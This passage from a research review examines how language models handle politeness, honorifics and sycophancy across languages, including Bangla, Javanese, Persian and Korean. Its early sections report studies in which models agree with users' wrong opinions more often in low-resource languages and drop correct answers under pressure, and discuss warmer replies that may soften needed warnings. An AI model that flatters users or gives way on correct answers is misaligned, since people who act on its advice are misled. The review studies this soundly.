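| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The average across the six models rose from 27 per cent in high-resource languages to 37 per cent in low-resource ones and 48 per cent in the zero-shot tier. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones. Shah and colleagues call the effect universal, but Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M each did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

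The bigger problem is that a model choosing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. A rise from 27 to 48 per cent could therefore mean that the models were getting worse at telling the replies apart, rather than more eager to agree. Random choice is a weaker explanation for rates above 50 per cent, and several models exceeded 70 per cent on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But in the published examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's words, and repeated words are easy to predict. A model with very limited ability in Khmer might favour the agreeing reply for that reason alone.

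Shah and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how models split text into tokens. Models often break text in languages with little training data into many small fragments, and the researchers argue that this weakens what the models learned about when to disagree. Sycophancy rose with tokens per word in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but not in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which handle Indian scripts more efficiently.

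They call this causal evidence, which is too strong. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M also had more training aimed at those languages, which could explain the result even if tokens played no role. The measure is also doubtful because it counts the text between two spaces as a word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not put spaces between words. This inflates their token counts, and they are among the languages with the most sycophancy.

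### Not knowing and giving way

A model can agree with a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or because it yields to pressure. To separate the two, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) asked three models factual questions in six languages, then challenged each answer, for example by telling the model that it was incorrect and should reconsider.

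Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English, but it also changed its answers under pressure most often in English. On one set of questions, it changed 64 per cent of its correct answers in English, compared with 10 per cent in Japanese, its least accurate language. GPT 5.4 mini was the most accurate of the three models and changed its answers least often, switching away from between 21 and 23 per cent of its correct answers on average. Llama 3.1 8B's most common failure was to give a wrong answer and then change it under pressure.

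More training data in a language therefore does not guarantee that a model will hold to its answers. All six languages have plenty of data, so these results do not rule out a real increase in agreement in the lowest-resource languages. But they do show that an overall rate of agreement can hide different problems. Llama would benefit from better command of the language, while Qwen in English needs to keep the answers it already gets right.

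None of this lets us infer directly that more deferential answers are worse. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with opinions but did not record how polite or deferential the replies were, and they tested small open models rather than Claude. Their resource tiers also fit Anthropic's results poorly. They class both Arabic and Russian as high-resource, but Claude was warmest in Arabic and Hindi, while Russian was one of the languages in which it was most rigorous. A shortage of data might help explain Claude's warmth in Hindi, which they class as low-resource, but not in Arabic.

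### Languages and users the study leaves out

Anthropic chose the 20 languages because they are the most common on Claude.ai, and did not select any for being low-resource. The results therefore give little information about how Claude treats speakers of Khmer or Lao, the languages with the most worrying sycophancy results. If speakers of a language find Claude unhelpful, they may also never use it enough for their language to be included in such a sample.

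The study has no human baseline either. Nobody asked experienced advisers in India or Russia to review the same plans, so it is unclear how frank a local expert would be. Claude could be warmer in Hindi than in Russian and still be blunter than a Hindi-speaking adviser. The results therefore cannot show whether Claude over-applies or under-applies local norms of politeness in either language.

The researchers also did not ask users what they wanted. Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation is desirable and proposes interviewing users about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions. Interviewers should ask about wording and judgement separately. The bakery's owner might well prefer a gentle reply in Hindi, but would presumably still want to know about the loan. Whether it is unfair to tell only the Russian speaker depends partly on how much harm the omission does.

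## Why models miss the local norm in different directions

The five cases do not share a single direction of error.

| Language | Behaviour tested | Direction of error | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali and Hindi | Honorifics in biographies | Possibly too many when some models write in Bengali; too few when they translate into either language | Wikipedia, and the preferences of two speakers per language |
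| Bangla | Choosing a word for "you" | Too formal more often than too familiar | Answers agreed by native speakers |
| Javanese | Speech level in short conversations | Mostly too plain | Levels the researchers expected under the taught rules |
| Persian | Offers, refusals and compliments | Too little taarof | Expectations from 15 sources, reviewed by native speakers |
| Twenty languages | Warmth and rigor of Claude's replies | Unknown; warmer in Hindi and Arabic | None |

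Models are most clearly too polite in Bangla, which has a moderate amount of text, and they are too plain in Javanese, the only clearly low-resource language with a human baseline. Models are therefore not always too polite in low-resource languages, but one language is not enough to show that they are generally too plain.

A model's level of politeness can vary between languages and tasks. GPT-4o used about as many honorifics as Wikipedia when it wrote Bengali biographies, but far fewer when it translated them. In Javanese, it did no better than a program that always used the plainest style.

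### The register of the training text

A model trained mostly on news and official documents should write formally, and one trained mostly on casual text should write plainly. Differences in training data could therefore explain why some models are too formal for the local norm and others too plain.

Some formal text is very deferential. In a pilot study, Mukherjee and colleagues found that newspapers used honorifics for almost everyone. They suggest this is partly because newspapers mostly cover politicians, celebrities and other high-status people, and partly because editors insist on respectful language. Sijan and colleagues suspect that models overuse *apni* because the most plentiful Bangla sources are formal, though they did not examine any model's training data.

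Encyclopedias are less predictable in their level of politeness. Bengali Wikipedia uses honorifics in most biographies, but Javanese Wikipedia mostly uses the plainest style, and Aji and Cohn report that Sundanese Wikipedia is also casual. Encyclopedia articles also seldom need the word "you", so even a large encyclopedia may teach a model little about choosing between *apni* and *tui*.

*In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues, 2023) studied formality in XGLM and BLOOM, two early multilingual models that were not chatbots and so just continued the text they were given. The researchers gave them neutral openings of one to three words, such as "The" or "They", and a proficient speaker of each language labelled each continuation as formal, informal or too incoherent to judge. The table shows the percentage of formal continuations minus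 the percentage of informal ones.

| Model | Arabic | Bengali | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 2.9B | 92 | −3 | 14 | 41 | 58 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 83 | 33 | 8 | 32 | 45 |
| BLOOM 3B | 100 | −6 | −6 | −1 | 79 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 100 | −3 | −13 | 14 | 67 |

The Spanish and Arabic results fit the explanation well. Most of the Spanish output resembled news or Wikipedia articles, and the largest part of BLOOM's Arabic training text came from a collection dominated by Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

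Bengali is harder to explain. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that both models tend to be formal in all five languages, but BLOOM was slightly informal in Bengali and English. Each number is based on about 100 continuations, so a difference of less than 20 points could be due to chance. Three of the four Bengali results show no clear tendency. If Bengali text were enough to make a model formal, these models should have been formal too.

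The study is only a rough guide to pronouns, because its labels also covered vocabulary, dialect and layout. The definitions also varied by language. A single dialect word was enough to label an Arabic text informal, while in French even ordinary, neutral language counted as informal. Some of the contrast between the two languages therefore comes from how the labels were defined.

Both models also tended to match the style of longer prompts. In Bengali, they continued informal text informally at least 87 per cent of the time. If newer models do the same, the formal wording of an exam question about an aunt and her niece could make *apni* more likely. Rewording the Bangla benchmark's questions casually would test this.

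The evidence that a shortage of formal text matters is somewhat better for Javanese. Aji and Cohn found that the formal and casual versions of sentences differ just as much in Madurese, with a BLEU overlap of 7.3 out of 100, as in Javanese, with 8.0. Yet the models had no consistent trouble with formal Madurese, which suggests that krama isn't hard simply because it differs so much from ngoko.

Such a shortage could arise during data collection if the software that sorts web pages by language fails to recognize krama as Javanese. Aji and Cohn cite *One Country, 700+ Languages* as evidence that language identification works better for ngoko, but in four of the five comparisons published there, the software recognized krama at least as well as any of three regional varieties of ngoko. The percentages imply only 29 test items, so this evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to think that filters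 remove krama.

### Translation from English

A model translating from English has no honorifics to copy, which seems to make it use fewer in Bengali and Hindi. Mukherjee and colleagues had each model write biographies directly in both languages, and also write them in English and translate them into both. The table shows the percentage of texts with honorifics when the prompt included the person's name.

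| Model | Bengali, direct | Bengali, translated | Hindi, direct | Hindi, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.8 | 61.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 49.8 | 79.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.0 | 63.2 | 92.9 | 64.0 |
| Krutrim 2 | 97.3 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 35.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.8 | 35.2 | 17.9 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 27.3 | 46.5 | 72.9 | 49.9 |
| Wikipedia | 86.6 | – | 77.9 | – |

In each language, five of the six models used honorifics less often when translating biographies than when writing them directly, and every model's translations had fewer honorifics than Wikipedia. Llama used honorifics in nearly all the Bengali biographies it wrote directly but in only half of those it translated. A model can therefore use too many honorifics in one task and far too few in another, even in the same language.

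Labelling errors cannot explain a drop this large. Even if GPT-4o missed honorifics here as often as it did on Bengali Wikipedia, Llama's true figure for translations would be only about 57 per cent.

Missing information might explain some of the drop. The direct-writing prompt stated the person's age, reputation and other attributes, while the translation prompt gave only the name and the English paragraph. Translations without names were also erratic, with GPT-4o using honorifics in 48 per cent of the Bengali texts and Gemma in 87 per cent.

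If the translations in a model's training data resemble these, they would make the model plainer. Sijan and colleagues suspect the opposite, that models are too polite in Bangla because they learn mainly from "formal or translated" text. Formal text may well have that effect. Translated dialogue could also differ from these results, since a translator might handle "you" more cautiously than "she".

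English seems to reduce ceremony in Persian as well, since the models that Sadr and colleagues tested used taarof less reliably with English prompts.

### Training that rewards courtesy

Developers train a chatbot on large amounts of text, then usually train it further on replies that people or other models rate highly. If courteous replies get higher ratings, the chatbot may learn to be courteous in every language, whether or not the situation calls for it.

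There is little direct evidence for this. Ersoy and colleagues left the effect of such training to future work. Preference training can change how a model handles politeness, since it more than doubled Llama 3's score on scenes that called for taarof. But that training targeted one custom, so the result does not show how ordinary assistant training affects honorifics.

A general reward for courtesy would explain the errors in Bangla and Persian better than those in Javanese. It might encourage *apni* in Bangla and, in Persian, the warm thanks that are inappropriate in the taxi. But it should also encourage krama in Javanese, and the models that Farhansyah and colleagues tested wrote mostly in ngoko. They may have lacked the vocabulary for krama.

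Researchers could test this explanation by comparing released versions of an open model from before and after assistant training. If the preference for *apni* in the Bangla scenes already appears in the earlier version, it probably comes from the training text. If it appears only in the later version, it probably comes from the assistant training.

### Judges that cannot see register

Language models often judge replies in training and testing, and an error can persist if the judge doesn't detect it. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in an evaluation of Korean in-car assistants.

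The researchers tested three Korean speech levels. "It is raining" is *biga wa* in the casual *hae* style, *biga wayo* in the everyday polite *haeyo* style, and *biga omnida* in the formal *hapsyo* style. Eight language models judged whether replies used the required style, and average agreement with the majority view of three human annotators was 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Required style | Language model alone | With a check of verb endings |
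|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *Haeyo* | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *Hapsyo* | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Three of the judges agreed with the humans on only 39 per cent of the 54 *hapsyo* examples. The humans had accepted 21 of them, so a judge that approved every reply would have got the same score. These three judges may have approved nearly every reply.

A simple check improved agreement. A program splits the reply into sentences and looks at how each one ends. If a reply that should be in *hapsyo* contains a sentence ending in *-yo*, it fails immediately. The language model judges only the replies that pass.

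The improvement may be smaller on new material, because Jeong and colleagues added the check after seeing the judges fail during calibration and appear to have measured the gain on the same examples. The human annotators also agreed less about *hapsyo* than about the casual style, so the standard for *hapsyo* was less certain.

A judge that accepts every speech level leaves a model's existing tendencies uncorrected, rather than pushing it towards more formal or plainer speech. Those tendencies could be too formal in one language and too plain in another.

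The assistants had similar trouble when they wrote replies. The 11 models often confused *haeyo* and *hapsyo* even when the prompt stated the required style, so some register errors do not come from misreading a relationship.

Similar checks are possible in some other languages. Bangla verbs change with the pronoun, and a program that counted words from a dictionary identified Javanese speech levels fairly well. But checking word endings cannot show that a Persian guest should have refused the first cup of tea.

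### Why caution can favour the formal form

A model might also choose formal language because being too familiar is a worse mistake than being too formal. Sijan and colleagues suggest something like this when they call the preference for formal pronouns a "conservative strategy".

Let *p* be the probability that the listener expects the formal form. Let c_o be the cost of being too formal and c_u the cost of being too familiar. The expected costs are:

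formal form: (1 − p) × c_o

familiar form: p × c_u

The formal form is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × c_o < p × c_u

p > c_o / (c_o + c_u)

If both mistakes do equal harm, the threshold for using the polite form is 50 per cent, so the writer should choose whichever form is more likely to be expected. If being too familiar does four times as much harm as being too polite, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent.

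Suppose someone is writing to a friend's older cousin and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the cousin expects *apni* rather than the less formal *tumi*. If the penalty is 1 for being too formal and 4 for being too familiar, the expected penalty is 0.7 for *apni* and 1.2 for *tumi*. The writer should choose *apni*, even though it will be too formal 70 per cent of the time. A writer who knows the odds perfectly can therefore still make mostly overly formal mistakes.

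How bad each mistake is depends on the relationship. In a message to a sister, sounding cold might be four times as bad as sounding too familiar. The threshold for formality would then be 80 per cent, and a writer who kept using the threshold for strangers would sound oddly distant.

Because Bangla has three pronouns for "you", the cautious choice can be the middle one. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the listener expects *tui* (the most familiar), 40 per cent for *tumi* and 10 per cent for *apni* (the most formal). If each step too formal carries a penalty of 1 and each step too familiar a penalty of 4, the expected penalties are 2.4 for *tui*, 0.9 for *tumi* and 1.4 for *apni*.

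Caution should therefore produce many one-step errors, such as *tumi* for *tui*, and relatively few two-step errors. Sijan and colleagues report that several models often used *apni* where people preferred *tumi* or *tui*, but they do not say how often each happened. Frequent use of *apni* where only *tui* is acceptable would suggest that the model had misclassified the relationship or gave far too much weight to the harm of being too familiar.

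This explanation still needs testing. No one has measured these harms for Bangla speakers, and the four-to-one ratio is only an illustration. The benchmark's instructions also called for the conventional pronoun, so following them left no reason for caution. Caution alone also cannot explain why models use too little krama in Javanese.

### Telling caution from ignorance

A cautious model and one that does not know the norm could both answer *apni* when an aunt speaks to her niece. The probabilities in the Bangla study cannot distinguish the two, because they measure how likely a model was to give each answer, not what share of speakers it expected to choose that answer. A cautious model that expected 30 per cent of speakers to choose *apni* could still answer *apni* every time.

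A better experiment would ask the model for its estimate separately. For each scene, the model would estimate how many of 100 local speakers would choose each pronoun. It would write the character's line in a new conversation. Researchers would also ask a group of real speakers the same question about the pronoun.

If the model's estimates matched the speakers' answers but the lines it wrote were too formal, it would have learned the norm but not be following it. If its estimates were also too formal, the better explanation would be that it hadn't learned the norm. A model could have both problems, since uncertainty about the norm gives it more occasion to be cautious.

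The researchers could then change the penalty for each mistake without changing the scene. One version of the prompt would deduct four points for excessive familiarity and one for excessive formality, another would reverse the penalties, and a third would make them equal. With equal penalties, a model that was weighing them should choose the most likely pronoun, and its excess formality should disappear. If a model's estimates were accurate but it wrote *apni* whatever the penalties, it would have a fixed habit, perhaps from its training.

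The experiment also needs a version that names the required form. Without it, researchers testing a model in Javanese could mistake the model's limited vocabulary for a preference for ngoko.

### Languages with less data

None of these studies measures whether models choose the right level of respect in Nepali, Amharic, Tagalog or Thai. The study of how models correct false statements includes Yoruba but did not test honorifics. The evidence from Bangla and Javanese cannot show whether models are too respectful or too familiar in these other languages, though other researchers may have tested some of them.

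The gap is partly a matter of resources, which kept Mukherjee and colleagues from studying Nepali and Thai.

The closest evidence comes from Aji and Cohn's tests in Sundanese, which has about 32 million speakers, and Madurese, which has about 17 million. The tests cover formal and casual versions of both languages but did not require models to choose which style to use. A model could pass every test and still use the casual style when writing to a Sundanese grandmother.

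The possible causes don't lead to a simple prediction for Nepali either. The result could depend on whether Nepali text online is mostly news or casual conversation, and on whether the model is writing directly or translating. A first study could adapt the Bangla scenes, accept more than one answer where speakers do, and test both direct writing and translation. Testing only one could be badly misleading, given the 50-point gap between Llama's direct and translated Bengali.

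## When a politeness error is unfair

A model that writes the formal *apni* where an aunt would say the intimate *tui* has made a mistake in Bangla, but it has not necessarily wronged Bangla speakers. An error is a fairness failure only if it wrongs a group, and not if it is merely inaccurate or awkward. With most of the measurements so far, researchers cannot distinguish between these two kinds of error.

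*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. It recommends that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Whether excess politeness is unfair depends on the test applied: whether the model treats speakers of different languages differently, serves some of them worse than others, portrays a group as lesser, or ignores a difference that ought to matter.

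### Allocation and representation

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when an automated system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, among social groups. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognize that they exist.

Politeness errors could cause either allocational or representational harm. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications in Bangla, and the model marks down people who use the address forms of their own region. Those applicants lose interviews, which is an allocational harm. If the same model writes stories in which every Bengali character grovels, the stories cause representational harm by presenting Bengalis as servile, though nobody loses a job.

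Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms count in their own right. A critic of excess politeness therefore needs to show that the error demeans someone, but doesn't need to speculate that it will eventually lead to a lost job. None of the honorific studies discussed here measured allocational harms such as a lost job, loan or school place. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 gave such harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

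### Equal treatment

The simplest test of fairness is whether a model behaves the same way in every language. This is hard to define for honorifics, since even French and German speakers differ on when to use the polite "you".

Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, call identical behaviour "invariance" and contrast it with adaptation. They showed 491 people in the United States short English messages with suggested replies, and asked whether the suggestions should depend on features such as the sender's name, dialect or style. Participants were more willing to have replies adapt to style than to names, and were split over dialect. One participant thought correct, formal writing was "safer and more universal", while others wanted replies that matched the sender.

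Participants also rejected informal replies more often when the message was less casual (28.6 per cent of cases) than when it was casual (9.5 per cent). A system that gave everyone the same informal reply would therefore suit some senders much better than others. Because the participants judged English messages, their answers are weak evidence about honorifics, but they do show that people disagree about whether identical treatment is fair.

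Equal treatment is a better test of content than of wording. The safe dose of a medicine and the faults in a business plan are the same in whatever language the user asks, so it matters whether Claude's warmer manner in Hindi comes with less criticism. A model that changes its pronouns between languages but gives the same warning in each has treated its users equally in the way that matters.

### Equal service

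A model can also serve people unequally by giving appropriate replies more often in some languages than in others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, treats poor quality of service as a separate category of harm from allocation and representation. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides this category into alienation, extra labour and lost benefit. For example, a Bangla novelist who has to correct the pronouns in a model's dialogue does extra labour that an English novelist avoids.

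An error rate in one language cannot show that service is unequal. The figures below are invented.

| Invented case | Too formal in Bangla | Too formal in French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| B | 25% | 25% | none |

The Bangla result is the same in both cases. In case A, Bangla speakers get an overly formal pronoun five times as often as French speakers. In case B, the model performs equally badly for both groups, which is a good reason to improve it but not evidence of a disparity.

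Sijan and colleagues tested only Bangla, so their results cannot show that Bangla speakers get worse service than speakers of other languages.

Filling in the second column would take some care. French has two common words for "you" and Bangla has three, so a model that guessed at random would be wrong half the time in French and two thirds of the time in Bangla if each scene had one correct answer. The scenes could also differ in difficulty. One remedy is to subtract the error rate of native speakers on the same scenes:

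excess error = model's error rate − native speakers' error rate

Suppose native speakers miss the expected answer in 20 per cent of the Bangla scenes and 1 per cent of the French ones. In case A, the excess error is then 5 points in Bangla and 4 in French, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 1.

Equal error rates would not show that a model is fair, either. A developer could turn case A into case B by making the model's French worse, which would not help users in Dhaka. Errors at the same rate can also do unequal harm if they are mild in one language and insulting in another.

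*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports unequal service in a related setting. In its experiment, 118 Indian and American participants wrote short texts, some with suggestions from a model and some without. The suggestions raised the Americans' productivity more than the Indians', who had to put in more effort for a similar benefit. The experiment did not isolate politeness, but a study of honorifics would also need to compare groups using the same tool.

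A model can also serve speakers of the same language unequally. GPT-4o's kinship mistakes in Bangla mostly gave Hindu characters Muslim terms, and rarely the reverse. If the test included similar opportunities for each mistake, this imbalance is better evidence of unfairness than the overall rate of excess formality.

### Portraying a group as lesser

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, set a demanding standard for representational harm. A model's output must help to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, meaning an arrangement that gives some people more power, status or opportunity than others. They describe three ways of doing this:

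- Stereotyping treats a group's members as alike and different from other people, and makes the supposed trait a sign of true membership.
- Demeaning disempowers a group by marking it as different, without making the trait a sign of membership.
- Erasure ignores differences that matter socially, for example by denying that a group exists.

Stereotypes can also be flattering. Corvi and colleagues include the "model minority" myth as an example, which praises an ethnic group as uniformly successful. A model that portrayed Bengalis as endlessly courteous could therefore do harm even if the portrayal was flattering and no reader took offence.

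A single unnecessary *apni* falls well short of this standard. It makes the aunt sound distant but not servile, and it implies nothing about Bengalis in general. It also does not reinforce the age hierarchy that Bangla pronouns express, because using the pronoun for superiors with a niece reduces the difference in rank.

Other errors come closer to being unfair. Using Muslim kinship terms for Hindu families resembles erasure because it hides a difference between a majority and a minority. A model that used honorifics for men but not for women of similar standing would present the women as less worthy of respect. Hindi Wikipedia uses honorifics more often for men than for women, although profession may explain part of the gap.

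A model writing in English could also portray people as servile. If asked for a scene in an international office, it might have only the Indian employee apologize and say "sir". Researchers could test this by changing only the employee's nationality, counting the deferential phrases, and asking readers how competent and senior each employee seems. None of the honorific studies described here did this.

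### Noticing differences that matter

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models took identical treatment as the ideal. One of their own questions is about a shop that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads. Under US law, the shop can refuse a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

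They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half the questions in each set require distinguishing between groups, and half require treating them equally. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on the new questions.

Wang and colleagues did not test politeness, but their two measures adapt to it easily:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ cases that call for one

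contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

A test might compare a model's replies to Iranian and American users. In 100 cases the replies should differ, such as when someone asks how to answer a colleague's first offer of lunch. In another 100 they should be the same, such as when someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe. If the model adapts correctly in 60 of the first 100 cases and wrongly changes its advice in 20 of the others, its difference awareness is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 60 ÷ (60 + 20), or 0.75.

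A model that gave everyone the same reply would score zero for difference awareness. One that adapted correctly to every lunch offer but also softened every medical warning for Iranians would score a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Together, the measures detect both accepting lunch too eagerly and giving a patient a vaguer warning. Difference awareness is therefore a better test for politeness than equal treatment, which would penalize the model for handling lunch correctly.

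Telling a model to be fair can make the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues told models to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Prompting them to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. An instruction to "respect Iranian culture" might similarly produce more taarof in both appropriate and inappropriate situations.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, dispute the idea that models cannot recognize relevant differences. They suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. To test this, they had models first decide whether a situation justified different treatment, then answer the question. Across ten models and four sets of questions, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations. However, some models made the mistake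 in the first step instead, and correcting that step did not always improve the final answer.

For Bangla, the equivalent would be to have a model describe the relationship between two characters before writing their dialogue. That might help a model that can identify when *tui* is appropriate but defaults to *apni*. It would help less with a model that lacks the vocabulary for respectful Javanese.

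Neither study can settle which differences should count. Four of the eight question sets are based on the United States, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rest probably reflect Western values.

### The case that it is only a flaw of style

Excess politeness may not matter much. A Bangla speaker understands *apni* and can change it in seconds. The form suits strangers, and a chatbot is no closer to the user than a stranger is. Many users might prefer a model that is too polite to one that is too familiar.

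User studies give this view some support, because tone seems to have had little effect on overall satisfaction and formality sometimes helped. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes several experiments on chatbot tone. In one, people found an informal customer-service chatbot warmer than a formal one but rated the overall interaction about the same. In another, people looking at screenshots found a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it asked about their medical history.

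The same summary offers less support for the claim that people prefer formality. When users could set a chatbot's formality themselves, they chose, on average, a level between informal and moderately formal. The experiments varied general tone, and a relaxed tone is much less presumptuous than calling a stranger *tui*.

*MASSIVE* (2022) contains requests to a virtual assistant in 51 languages. In 36 of them, speakers mark politeness by their choice of pronoun or by avoiding pronouns, so the requests could also show which forms seem natural with a machine. They would not show which forms people want in return, since a customer might say *tumi* to an assistant and still expect *apni* back.

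The objection is persuasive for a single reply addressed to the user, because an error there does little harm and *apni* is often correct anyway. It is less persuasive when the errors accumulate or affect something other than the form of address.

### Where the cost could be larger

One reply to the objection is that a person who talks to an overly polite chatbot every day may find it increasingly distant. The finding that informal chatbots seem warmer makes this plausible, but the studies described here did not follow users of an honorific language for months to see whether they mind.

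The case for calling the error unfair is stronger for stories, subtitles and teaching material. A textbook in which close siblings call each other the formal *apni* would teach learners the wrong usage, and film subtitles that did the same would make a family sound estranged. The Bangla benchmark shows that models choose overly formal pronouns in such scenes, but it does not measure how many of these errors reach readers or how long writers and teachers spend correcting them.

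Softened advice would do the most damage because a borrower or patient could act on it. The experiments on warmer models give some evidence of this risk, but they did not test honorifics. A model can use the polite pronoun *apni* and still tell someone that their business will fail.

Speakers may also adapt to the tool. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the model's suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. Because the researchers assigned the suggestions at random, this is good evidence that a model can change how people write while they are using it. The experiment does not show whether the change lasts, or whether Bangla speakers would start using *apni* with their friends.

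### When the tool changes the user's own voice

A writing assistant can remove courtesies that the user chose deliberately. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) calls this "cultural ghosting", the loss of a regional variety's distinctive features while the message stays much the same. In the paper's example, a line of Indian office English, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

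The researchers collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English, and listed 108 expressions and constructions typical of the first three varieties. They then had five small open models rewrite every text under three prompts. The first was to make the writing more professional and grammatical, the second was to improve its clarity and grammar, and the third was to improve clarity and grammar while preserving the writer's cultural voice.

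The main measure is the Identity Erasure Rate:

erasure rate = (markers in original − markers in rewrite) ÷ markers in original

If an email contains three markers and one remains, the rate is (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. The reported average across all prompts was 10.26 per cent. With the request for professional writing, the average ranged from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 per cent for Mistral-7B.

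Counting the markers directly gives a much higher figure for the same prompt.

| Type of marker | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" becomes "Respond" | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 53.1% |

The figures most likely differ because the averages include texts with no markers to lose. The paper's definition excludes such texts, but its statistics include all 1,490 texts for each model, and the whole collection contains only 624 markers. The two sets of figures would agree if about a fifth of the texts had markers. In that case, the range for those texts would be roughly 16 to 94 per cent, and the headline figures would greatly understate the loss.

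Qwen may not be the best editor despite its low rate, because its rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals. They scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.86 for Mistral.

Asking the models to preserve cultural voice reduced the average erasure rate by 29 per cent compared with asking for professional writing. Some of that improvement was superficial: in Mistral's rewrites, the share of cases where a word such as "kindly" remained but lost its deferential force rose from 8 to 23 per cent.

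The models made these texts less ceremonious, which is the opposite of excess politeness. The harm also differs because the user had already chosen how much respect to show. Replacing "Respected sir" whenever someone asks for professional writing implies that ordinary Indian office English is unprofessional. That ranks one variety of English below another, which is closer to a representational harm than an unnecessary *apni* is.

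Still, the study does not prove that the editing was unfair. Some users who ask for more professional writing may want these changes, and no speakers of the three varieties judged the results. Navneet and colleagues also did not measure how often the models remove American expressions such as "touch base". Without that comparison, the figures have the same gap as the invented 25 per cent for Bangla. They do not show whether Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian writers lost more than Americans did.

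### How far researchers have treated politeness as a fairness matter

*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviews 106 papers on bias outside English, published up to the end of 2024. It sorts the biases into 24 categories, including gender, caste, religion and marital status, but not politeness, honorifics or register. About 87 per cent of the papers dealt with gender.

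This partly reflects how researchers define bias. The categories mostly describe people rather than model behavior such as politeness, so a study of whether women receive fewer honorifics would probably count under gender. The review also selected papers with words such as "bias", "fair" or "harm" in the title or abstract, so it could have missed work that treated honorifics purely as a linguistic skill. It ended before the main studies of Bengali, Javanese and Persian appeared.

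Language coverage is a clearer gap. Many of the papers tested several languages, and Gamboa and colleagues counted 376 single-language tests in total. Thirty were in Chinese, 16 in Hindi, 8 in Bengali, 5 in Persian, 2 in Nepali and none in Javanese. All the papers studied representational harms. Gamboa and colleagues attribute this focus to the shortage of non-English systems that allocate resources.

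The newer studies of honorifics mostly avoid calling their results unfair. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the models' departures from Wikipedia as gaps in "socio-cultural alignment", although they call the difference between men and women on Hindi Wikipedia a gender bias. Sijan and colleagues write of "cultural misalignment". That caution is justified for excess formality, because neither study compared the quality of service across languages or asked speakers whether the errors demeaned them.

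## Whether matching a community's norms is the right target

Researchers who report "cultural misalignment" assume that a model should align with the culture. For honorifics, this usually means norm matching, where the model behaves as the local community expects its own members to behave. Norm matching is a good guide to what a form of address will convey, but a poor one where a community shows some people less respect than others or where courtesy would hide something a person needs to know.

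### The case for norm matching

Someone who knows every Bangla verb ending but calls a stranger *tui* doesn't yet speak the language well. Politeness is part of knowing a language, so a company that offers a model as fluent in Bangla should expect users to judge the model's politeness as well as its grammar.

A model writing in Hindi has to follow some norm of politeness, because the Hindi for "She is a doctor" either shows respect or withholds it. A developer who ignores the local norm will end up following another one. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns against aligning every model to a "Silicon Valley default". Sadr and colleagues saw something similar in Persian, where models accepted offers with what the researchers called Western-style directness. Evidence from other areas is mixed. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy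 (2024) gave older models a moral values questionnaire in eight languages and found that some adapted to the language while others showed biases from their training data.

Speakers are also the authority on their own usage. *Apni* is respectful only because Bangla speakers treat it that way, so no outside expert could discover that they were wrong about it.

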